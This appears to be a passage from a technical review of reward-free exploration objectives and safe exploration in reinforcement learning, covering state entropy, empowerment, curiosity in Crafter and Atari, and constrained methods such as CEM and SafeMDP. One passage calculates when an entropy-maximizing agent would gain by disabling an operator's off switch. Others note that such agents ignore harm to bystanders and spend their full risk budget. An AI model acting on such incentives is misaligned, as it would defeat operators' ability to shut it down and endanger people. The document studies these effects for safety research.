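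Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found something similar when they measured action entropy relative to a uniform choice among the available actions. This removes the advantage of having more actions, so the best policy is to act at random, whether or not death is nearby.

### Causal entropic forces

An earlier proposal came from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider all the paths that a system subject to random disturbances could take from its present state x over a time τ. The entropy of these paths is S(x, τ), and they add a force

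F = T ∇S(x, τ),

which pushes the system toward states with more varied futures. T sets the strength of the force. The force disappears if the future is fully determined, if τ shrinks to zero, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere.

In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of a box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a third simulation, one disk knocked a smaller disk into a narrow tube, which released another disk trapped inside. The force acted only on the first disk, but the entropy included the paths of all three, so freeing the trapped disk increased the entropy. In a fourth simulation, two disks in separate compartments pushed on two handles at the same time and pulled an object within reach. Such behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energy and τ was longer than the system's natural timescale,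 such as the time the pole takes to fall through a half-circle.

Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise. But the calculation may not produce the reported behaviour. Kappen (2013) points out in *Comment* that the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. With Gaussian noise, the entropy of each step depends only on the noise's strength. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, a path has the same entropy from any starting point, so the force is zero.

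Walls that reflect the particle don't make the entropy depend on the starting point, because they only fold the paths back. Walls that absorb it would, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the disk results, but not the particle or pole results.

His objection doesn't rule out the idea in worlds where some states have more possible successors than others. If an agent moves at random behind each of the three doors, its T-step paths have an entropy of T log 4 in the larger room, T log 2 in the smaller room and zero in the off-state.

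### Using up options

Keeping options open and covering states can require opposite actions. Suppose the room of four contains a vase that the agent can break but not repair, and the state records whether it is intact. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce the agent's options. An agent that maximizes entropy across runs spends equal time in the four states with an intact vase and the four with a broken one, so it breaks the vase in half of its runs.

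Breaking the vase can also create new states. If the agent can push the largest shard into any of the four cells, there are 16 states with a broken vase and four with an intact one. The across-run maximizer now breaks the vase in 80% of these runs, and the single-run maximizer breaks it every time.

Maximizing state entropy discourages danger to the agent but not danger to others, because only danger to the agent reduces coverage. If each step in one of four cells carries a 1% chance of falling into the off-state, an agent that keeps returning to that cell will eventually fall, so over a long run it does better to cover only the other three. If the cell instead carries a 1% chance of injuring a bystander who isn't part of the state, the agent has as much reason to visit it as any other cell.

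An across-run maximizer benefits from sometimes visiting the off-state, which affects how it would respond to an off switch. If an operator switches the agent off at the start of 10% of runs, it can still reach log 7 by taking the off-state door in about 5% of the remaining runs, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. If the operator shuts it down in half of all runs, the best possible entropy falls to 1.59 nats, and disabling the switch would help. In a world with a million cells, the agent would gain from disabling the switch if the operator used it in more than about one run in a million. With single-run scoring, the agent loses all the entropy it could have gained in each run that the operator shuts down.

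All these numbers depend on how states are represented. If the representation records only which door the agent took, the across-run maximizer chooses each door a third of the time, and the single-run maximizer has no preference because every run scores zero. If the switched-off machine has a light with ten random colours, like the lit room earlier, and the representation includes the colour, the across-run maximizer switches itself off in 10 of every 16 runs, and the single-run maximizer switches itself off every time.

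## Do reward-free explorers collect resources and tools in games?

In the locked storeroom example, an agent that maximizes state entropy fetched the key because the key opened six more cells. Survival games test the same idea on a larger scale, with many kinds of objects whose uses the agent has to discover.

A result counts as evidence only if an agent with no reward for items or survival gathers more, makes more tools or survives longer than a random agent. The agent must also collect more than the distance it travels would explain, because an agent that walks further comes across more resources.

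### Crafter without a reward

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies and skeletons. The episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

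The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, drinking, defeating a zombie and waking up. Many depend on earlier ones. The player needs wood to build a table, a table to make a wooden pickaxe, the pickaxe to mine stone, and stone to build a furnace. The longest chain leads to an iron pickaxe and a diamond.

Hafner tested two agents that received no reward from the game. One used the prediction-error method RND. The other, Plan2Explore, learns a model of the game and plans toward situations where it expects to gain information. Both trained for one million steps, with ten runs each, and Hafner compared them with an agent that acted at random. The table shows the share of training episodes in which each agent unlocked an achievement.

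| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Collect coal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Place a furnace | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Make a stone sword | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% |
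| Wake up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% |
| Overall score | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The overall score is a geometric mean over all 22 achievements, so it gives extra weight to rare ones. For comparison, the best agent trained on the game's reward scored 10.0%, and human experts scored 50.5%. Hafner writes that the explorers occasionally made stone swords, but their success rate rounds to 0.0%, so they did this in fewer than one episode in 2,000.

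Plan2Explore and RND both collected wood about twice as often as the random agent and made wooden pickaxes about ten times as often. But if we add up the success rates for all 22 achievements, the random agent unlocked the most per episode, with 2.3 against 2.1 for Plan2Explore and 1.9 for RND. Its lead came from the achievement for waking up. Without that achievement, the order reverses, with 1.3 for the random agent, 1.6 for Plan2Explore and 1.8 for RND.

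The explorers also didn't necessarily keep gathering. The return is roughly the number of achievements minus a small penalty for lost health. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, RND's average return was 0.7, compared with 2.1 for the other two, although all three varied a lot. Hafner expects this of agents without a reward, which may stop repeating a task after doing it a few times.

Crafter's controls also make tools easy to produce. Ten of its 17 actions place an object or make a tool, and each one works whenever the player has the materials and is standing in the right place. An agent that tries every action while carrying wood near a table will therefore make a pickaxe without planning to.

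### A state-entropy agent in Crafter

Unlike RND and Plan2Explore, APT, the nearest-neighbour method, maximizes state entropy. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) trained it on a slightly easier version of Crafter. They also trained NovelD, which rewards crossing from familiar into novel territory, and an agent rewarded for achievements and health. Each agent had 13 training runs of one million steps. For comparison, 24 adults and 26 children played for up to 20 minutes without being told of any goal.

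The adults outscored APT and NovelD on every measure of exploration, and the agent with the achievement reward outscored both on most measures. APT had lower state entropy than the other trained agents, even though it was trained to maximize entropy.

The choice of representation may explain part of this. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over a short description of the game, covering what the player was facing, what it was carrying, and whether its food, water, energy or health had just gone up, but not its movement. APT maximized entropy over its own features, so it could have visited states that varied widely in those features but little in this description.

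The human players with higher state entropy also unlocked more achievements. This is weak evidence that seeking variety leads to gathering resources. The state description includes the inventory, so a player who makes a new tool enters a new state by definition.

Lidayan and colleagues scored map coverage separately from achievements, which is necessary for testing whether agents gather resources. However, they didn't examine whether the agents collected more than would be expected from the routes they took.

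### More achievements with a thousand times the training

Two studies from 2026 used Craftax-Classic, a much faster implementation of Crafter, which let them train for a billion steps. Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC, their method, which rewards hard-to-predict futures. Without any task reward, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, ICM, a count-like bonus or random actions. It also did much better in Crafter than the temporal-distance method of Jiang and colleagues.

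They suggest that C-TeC does well because it looks ahead to states with many possible futures instead of back at what the agent has already seen. A player carrying wood and stone has more possible futures than one with empty hands, so this would be a reason to gather resources. But in Craftax-Classic, nearly all the futures that C-TeC samples lie within a few steps, so its rewards measure only what might happen very soon, although the agent can still plan ahead for those rewards.

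In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to maximize empowerment. One policy learns to carry out many distinguishable skills, and another learns to reach states from which those skills have the most varied results. In each episode, the second policy acts for 100 steps, and then the agent carries out one randomly chosen skill for 900. Over five training runs, the agent unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode. They report that the previous best for an agent with only an intrinsic reward was C-TeC's result of about 5.5.

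In one episode, the agent first collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword. Depending on the skill it used, it then made a pickaxe, mined stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy. Early in one training run, it walled itself in with plants and tables when enemies appeared.

The agent gathers items partly because Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the 12 inventory entries, and an agent rewarded for influence over its inventory has to collect things. They left out health and hunger because an agent that sought influence over these might learn to lower them as well as raise them.

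The reward encouraged survival less directly, since it didn't include health. The agent avoided and killed zombies and skeletons, presumably because a dead player can't change its inventory. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting, which suggests that crafting isn't just a by-product of learning to survive.

The comparison with C-TeC doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment. Ji and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, and their method also restarted the game from copied states to gather extra experience. The restarts added 0.9 simulator steps for every ordinary one, and they didn't count the extra steps toward the billion.

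### Minecraft and prior knowledge

*Voyager* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that does not learn from rewards. The language model GPT-4, instructed to discover diverse things, proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, and saves the program if it works. Over three trials per method, the agent travelled 2.3 times as far as other language-model agents, which gathered mostly basic materials. One of them, ReAct, finished its trials with four, four and two kinds of items, including bamboo, sand and spruce logs. Another, AutoGPT, collected eleven kinds in its first trial, including leather, pork and a crafting table.

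Voyager's design makes it likely to gather resources, even though it appears to choose to do so. *VoyagerVision* (2025) reports that GPT-4 receives information about nearby blocks and the inventory when it picks the next task. A second GPT-4 call checks whether the task succeeded and reports problems, such as too little iron for a sword.

GPT-4 had also learned about Minecraft before it began to play. *Lomekwi* (2026), which studies how language-model agents discover tools, gives the example of rotten flesh, which players usually get by killing zombies. An agent new to the game would have to find this out, but GPT-4 had already learned it. Voyager's behaviour therefore doesn't show that an agent with a coverage objective would discover the value of tools, because it came from a well-informed player that was asked for variety.

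*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) compared intrinsic measures with task rewards. In Minecraft, the entropy of what an agent saw had a correlation of 0.98 with its task reward, and information gain had a correlation of 0.91. In another game, the correlation for entropy was only 0.19. Even the high correlation in Minecraft doesn't show that seeing more of the game leads to higher reward, because an agent that gets better at a task may see more of the game as a result.

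### Why curious agents stay alive

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early test of exploration without external rewards. It trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' only reward was their error in predicting features of the next image.

They also removed the signal that tells the learning algorithm an episode has ended. With that signal, death cuts off all future reward, so any always-positive reward encourages the agent to survive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, one point for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death is just another transition, after which the game restarts and the agent can keep earning rewards.

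The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well. In Breakout, each brick the agent destroys makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall.

The agents therefore avoided death because of the reset that followed it. The same kind of reset had the opposite effect on the surprise minimizer SMiRL, which ended its Doom episodes early. In Crafter, the player always starts a new episode with an empty inventory, but on a map it has never seen.

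Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features earned more points than random agents in 75% of the Atari games, and those with fixed random features did so in 70%. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

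These scores don't measure gathering directly, and games may be unusually favourable to curious agents. Burda and colleagues point out that designers arrange games so that progress leads to new scenes. An agent looking for new scenes will then make progress and collect whatever it needs on the way. This may not happen in an environment that nobody designed to be interesting.

### A key in Montezuma's Revenge

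Zhang and colleagues provide the closest Atari evidence for a state-entropy objective, using a method that maximizes Rényi entropy over state-action pairs. Their agent explored *Montezuma's Revenge* for 200 million steps without a reward. It visited slightly more rooms and earned more points than RND.

They then trained new policies on the recorded data alone, with a reward for passing through a particular distant room. These policies picked up the only key in the first room and used it to open the correct door, so the exploring agent must have collected the key often enough to provide examples.

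This fits the prediction that a coverage-seeking agent will fetch a key to reach more places. But the screen also shows the player's items and points, so picking up the key produces a new state before the agent opens anything.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a policy trained on this data scored 8,100 points, compared with 4,740 for one trained on RND's. Those policies were rewarded for points, so their scores measure how useful the data was rather than what the explorer itself collected. The same applies to APT's Atari scores, which were also measured after training with the game's score as the reward.

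### Two reasons to pick something up

Most of these agents maximized prediction error, information gain or empowerment, so agents that maximize state entropy may behave differently. Viteri and colleagues showed with the alarm example that such rewards can favour opposite actions in the same environment.

A visible inventory can also encourage an agent to collect useless objects. Like the key that the agent could carry around, an object that opens nothing can still add new states, sometimes as many as a useful object adds. If an agent covers 100 cells evenly, a pickaxe that opens another 100 cells doubles the number of positions. A useless pebble that the agent can pick up and put down anywhere also doubles the number of states, if the state records whether the agent is holding it. Either object raises the maximum entropy by 0.69 nats.

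In a game like Crafter, the inventory could contribute more to state entropy than the map. The map has 4,096 cells, so the agent's position can contribute at most 8.3 nats. If an agent could carry between zero and nine of each of six materials, there would be a million possible inventories, which could contribute up to 13.8 nats. An agent that covered all the inventories evenly would spend most of its effort changing how much of each material it carried and, as in the example with coins, wouldn't hoard materials.

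Episode length also complicates the comparison. An agent that finds water may live longer and pass more trees, so it can collect wood in a larger share of episodes even if it collects no faster. Researchers would therefore need to report items collected per step as well as per episode.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could separate these explanations by varying two things in a Crafter-like world. The first is whether a collectible is useful, like a pickaxe, or inert, with both kinds equally common and equally easy to pick up. The second is whether the representation used to compute the intrinsic reward includes the inventory. The policy should receive the inventory as input in both cases, since otherwise it can't plan to use a tool. Any object the agent takes should reappear at once, or its absence from the map would count as a new state.

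The possible causes then lead to different predictions:

| Why the agent gathers | Inert objects, inventory counted | Useful tools, inventory not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tools give access to new places | Little gathering | Gathering |
| Collecting changes the counted state | Gathering | Little gathering |
| The agent passes objects while exploring | Some gathering | Some gathering |

The researcher could measure how much collecting results from travel alone by adding a scripted player that follows the explorer's routes as far as it can and chooses its other actions at random. A state-entropy agent and a prediction-error agent should use the same learning algorithm and amount of training, so that only the objective differs.

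None of the Crafter, Minecraft and Atari studies described above made this comparison, but the methods for it exist. Ji and colleagues let the policy observe the whole game but computed the reward from the inventory alone. Computing it from the map position alone would give the condition in which the inventory doesn't count toward the reward. Mohamed and colleagues similarly restricted the reward to the position of the torso in their work with robots.

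Survival needs a separate test, in which the researcher changes what happens after the agent dies. In one version the agent would return to the familiar start, and in another it would arrive somewhere it had never been. If curious agents avoid death only because the restart is familiar, they should avoid it in the first version and seek it in the second, at least until the new places become familiar too.

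## Can an agent maximize coverage within safety constraints?

State entropy does not distinguish hazardous states from safe ones. An agent rewarded with −log d(s) gets more reward at the edge of a cliff than in places it has visited more often. In *CEM*, Yang and Spaan (2023) trained policies in three simple environments with forbidden areas, using MEPOL, the nearest-neighbour method that spreads out the current policy's visits. The policies covered the forbidden areas along with everything else.

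The usual remedy is a limit on cost. The agent incurs a cost c(s) in each state, for example 1 in a hazardous state and 0 elsewhere, and the problem becomes

maximize H(d) subject to Σ d(s)c(s) ≤ b,

where b is the highest average cost per step that the designer accepts. The cost can include harm that the state leaves out, such as injury to a bystander, as long as the designer can measure it. Because the limit is linear in d, standard solvers still work in small, known environments.

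### The agent spends its whole risk budget

Suppose an agent can move freely among seven cells, one of them hazardous, and may spend at most 5% of its time in the hazardous one. Without the limit, it would spend a seventh of its time (14.3%) in each cell, for an entropy of log 7 = 1.95 nats. With the limit, the best policy spends exactly 5% of its time in the hazardous cell and 15.8% in each of the others:

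H = −0.05 log 0.05 − 0.95 log(0.95/6) = 1.90 nats.

Avoiding the hazardous cell altogether would give an entropy of log 6 = 1.79 nats. Entropy rises with the share of time spent in that cell until it reaches one seventh, so the agent uses up any smaller allowance. Each additional percentage point of time there adds less entropy, from 0.038 nats for the first to 0.013 for the fifth, so a stricter limit leaves the agent with a stronger incentive to use the full allowance.

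A designer who sets a limit should therefore expect the agent to reach it. In a run of 1,000 steps, a 5% limit allows 50 hazardous steps on average. If each has a 1% chance of damaging the robot, the chance of damage over 50 steps is about 40%. The hazardous steps can also be spread very unevenly across runs. If the hazardous cell is an off-state, for example, the agent can meet the limit by ending 5% of its runs there.

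A fixed penalty can produce the same policy. If the agent loses λ nats for each step in the hazardous cell, the best policy visits that cell exp(−λ) times as often as each safe cell. With six safe cells, λ = 1.15 puts the agent in the hazardous cell 5% of the time. But the right penalty depends on the environment. With 60 safe cells, an even spread would put the agent there only 1.6% of the time, and no penalty would be necessary.

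### CEM: adjusting the penalty during training

Yang and Spaan's algorithm, CEM ("constrained entropy maximization"), finds the penalty by trial and error. It uses episodes of fixed length and limits the expected total cost of an episode. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states and costs.
2. Update a safety weight ω by adding η × (average cost − limit), where η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set ω to zero.
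3. Change the policy to increase the estimated entropy minus ω times the expected cost. Stop when the new state distribution differs too much from the old one.

The entropy estimate and the stopping rule come from MEPOL. If the limit is 20, the average cost is 50 and η is 0.01, ω rises by 0.3 and the next policy is more cautious. Once the cost drops below the limit, ω falls and the policy takes more risks again.

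Step 2 uses the actual total costs, but step 3 uses discounted costs because totals over a long episode give a noisy signal about which actions to change. Yang and Spaan show that the two are nearly proportional when episodes are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the weight can adjust to compensate for the difference. They also derive an approximate convergence result, which assumes that each policy update comes within a fixed error of the best state distribution for the current ω. Training a neural network doesn't ensure this.

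They tested CEM without any task reward in five environments, with ten runs each:

- a flat area with a hazard in the centre;
- a car in a valley that must not go too far left;
- a cart that balances a pole and must stay within a certain region;
- a simple robot among hazards and a vase, with 36 state variables;
- a simulated car among hazards and moving obstacles, with 56.

MEPOL explored widely in all five environments but broke the cost limits. A version of SAC with a cost limit and no reward except action entropy learned to be safe. It explored reasonably well in the valley and pole environments, but poorly in the other three. Adding a nearest-neighbour bonus generally helped, though not enough to change this pattern. Only CEM ended with broad coverage and costs within the limit in all five.

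### Using a safe explorer as a guide

Yang and Spaan then used the trained explorers to guide new agents with tasks such as reaching a goal or pressing the correct button. The method comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023). The new agent, called the student, earns extra reward for acting like the guide, and this reward is larger while the student is unsafe. The guide can also take over for the rest of an episode as soon as the student incurs a cost.

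The quality of the guide mattered in both tasks. Students guided by MEPOL's over-exploring policy soon earned high rewards but were not clearly safer than agents without a guide. Students guided by the cautious action-entropy policy stayed safe but performed worse than agents that learned from scratch. Students guided by CEM's policy learned quickly and stayed within the limit. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger of MEPOL's guide, because Yang and Spaan turned off the takeover mechanism for that guide alone.

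The guide learns by making mistakes, so Yang, Simão and colleagues train it in a simulator or laboratory where unsafe actions are acceptable. They prove that a guide that is safe there is also safe in the real task if the actions are the same, the real task's safety limit is no stricter, and the same behaviour has the same expected cost in both. If the real costs differ, the guide may provide no useful information about safety.

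### A guarantee for the final policy

Methods that adjust a weight tend to overshoot. Suppose training alternates between a policy that spends 1% of its time in the hazardous cell and one that spends 9%. The average is the permitted 5%, but if training stops after the second policy, the final agent breaks the limit.

Earlier guarantees allowed this. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that alternates between updating the policy and the weight. It proves that the method's errors in the objective and the constraint shrink as T^(−1/3) over T updates, but these are averages over all the policies produced during training. A designer could deploy a mixture of all the policies, as Hazan and colleagues do, but in the example half the runs would still use the 9% policy.

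Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove a guarantee for the last policy, which is the one a designer would deploy. Their method maximizes

H(d) − β · max(0, cost − b)²,

where d is the discounted distribution over state-action pairs and β is fixed. The agent estimates d from a batch of runs and gives each state-action pair the reward

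−log d(s,a) − 2β · max(0, cost − b) · c(s,a).

It then makes one ordinary policy-gradient update, collects a new batch and repeats. The penalty changes immediately with the current cost, so no separate weight can lag behind the policy.

The squared penalty is very small just above the limit, so the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit slightly. When the objective is applied to the states in the seven-cell example, the best policy spends 8.2% of its time in the hazardous cell with β = 10, 5.5% with β = 100 and 5.1% with β = 1,000. To bring the expected errors in both entropy and cost below ε, β must therefore grow as 1/ε. The proof requires on the order of 1/ε⁶ runs in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 64.

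The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that

- the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with its parameters;
- small changes in the distribution d correspond to small changes in those parameters, which Wolf and colleagues verify for policies that store separate parameters for each state;
- some finite penalty per unit of excess cost would make the unconstrained problem as hard to improve on as the constrained one, a condition called strong duality.

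Strong duality holds for an ordinary limit on average cost if at least one policy meets the limit. Entropy also needs the kind of smoothing that Hazan and colleagues used.

Wolf and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four holes in the middle. Each step in a hole had a cost of 50, every other step had a cost of −0.001, and the average cost could not exceed zero, so the agent could be in a hole for at most about one step in 50,000. In a second test, a cart had to stay within two units of the centre while swinging up a hanging pole. The table shows how often policies from late in training met each criterion, over ten runs in the grid world and five with the cart.

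| Criterion | Penalty method | Ying and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: over the limit by at most 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| Grid: over the limit by at most 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart: over the limit by at most 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| Cart: over the limit by at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| Cart: pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

In the grid, an excess of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.2% of the time in holes. The cart has continuous states, so the theorem doesn't apply to that test. β didn't need exact tuning. In the grid, once β was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further slowed training but hardly changed the final entropy.

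The cart also used up its risk budget. Early policies focused on swinging up the pole, while later ones moved the cart to the edge of the permitted region, which let them swing the pole up sooner and explore more.

Action entropy can have the opposite effect near a boundary. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that, under constraints, action entropy draws agents toward states where many future actions remain safe. These agents have some protection if their actions go slightly wrong, whereas a coverage agent at the edge of the permitted region has little.

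A constraint can also keep an explorer close to known behaviour. In a third test, Wolf and colleagues limited the KL divergence from a policy that always headed for the centre of an area. As they raised the limit, the agent's visits spread more evenly over the area.

### One limit for a whole team

When two robots collide, it's unclear whose safety limit the collision should count against. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) compares separate limits for each agent with one limit on the team's total cost. The agents also receive a bonus for rare observations, based on counts or nearest neighbours. A team limit is more flexible, since one agent can take more risks if the others take fewer. But it doesn't protect any particular agent, and estimating the team's costs requires every agent's observations, which becomes difficult for large teams.

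*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) reports the full results, with ten runs per method. In one set of tests, several rovers had to observe the same site at the same time without colliding. Rovers with either individual or shared safety limits did about as well as unconstrained ones, with half as much unsafe behavior. The shared limit worked better in the largest teams.

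The rovers' bonus was weighted by the value of each site, so those tests weren't purely about coverage. In another set of tests, three agents faced an opponent and learned to cooperate and avoid collisions, even though they received only the observation bonus during training. Agents with a task reward and a collision limit but no observation bonus sometimes stood still, which prevented collisions but failed the task.

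When six rovers had a tight safety limit of two, those with an action-entropy bonus performed worst. Their random moves kept causing collisions, and the safety weight grew without bound. Action entropy helped Massiani and colleagues' agents because it steered them to places where random moves were harmless, but a crowded team may have few such places.

### Staying where return is possible

CEM and the penalty method learn about a limit partly by exceeding it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the term "safe exploration" only when the final policy and every policy used during training are safe. Meeting this standard requires some prior knowledge. For example, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) applies a cost limit to every episode of reward-free exploration and assumes the agent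 starts with a baseline policy known to be safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get back there with probability at least δ. The agent doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics, but it needs a prior belief that assigns a probability to each possible version of them.

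This definition applies to policies because the same state can be safe to visit briefly and unsafe to stay in. In a cell with a 1% risk of a fatal fall per step, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving ten steps but no chance of surviving forever. The agent must also have one return plan that works in every world it considers possible. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough if it is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal.

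Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average of the possible dynamics and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain about them. It first finds the best way home from every state, and then the most informative exploration policy that meets the condition. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. The penalty makes the agent overcautious. In one grid world, the algorithm treated a move with a 20% risk of no return as if the risk were twice as high.

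They tested it with a simulated rover on a map of Mars, where the rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. The exploration reward was for learning the terrain's heights, not for state entropy. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about those heights in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
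| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The constraint therefore improved exploration, although a looser one worked much better than a strict one. The rover applies the constraint each time it plans, so the total risk over a run can exceed the 2% allowed each time.

### Expanding a known safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require every visited state to be safe. Each state has an unknown safety score that must stay above a threshold. The agent knows where each action leads, has a starting set of safe states, and knows how quickly the score can change between nearby states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats four steps:

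1. Use past measurements to calculate a lower bound on the score of each state in the safe set.
2. Identify nearby states that must also be safe. For example, if a state's score is at least 3 above the threshold and scores change by at most 1 per metre, every state within 3 metres is safe.
3. Add only those states that the agent can reach safely and from which it can return to the previous set through safe states.
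4. Travel to the most uncertain state whose measurement might expand the set, and measure its score.

With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state during training and eventually finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee depends on the assumptions about the score. If the ground can drop more sharply than these assumptions allow, step 2 can label a cliff as safe.

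Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version without the return requirement got stuck, and one without the safety threshold eventually attempted an unsafe slope. The test used a less cautious setting than the theorem requires, meant to keep each round safe but not the whole run.

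A safety constraint that must hold at every step can reduce coverage far more than a limit on average cost. Suppose the hazardous cell is the only passage between two groups of three safe cells. An agent allowed to spend 5% of its steps there can cross back and forth, stay longer in the safe cells, and reach an entropy of 1.90 nats. An agent that must never enter the hazardous cell stays on the side where it began, so its entropy can't exceed log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.
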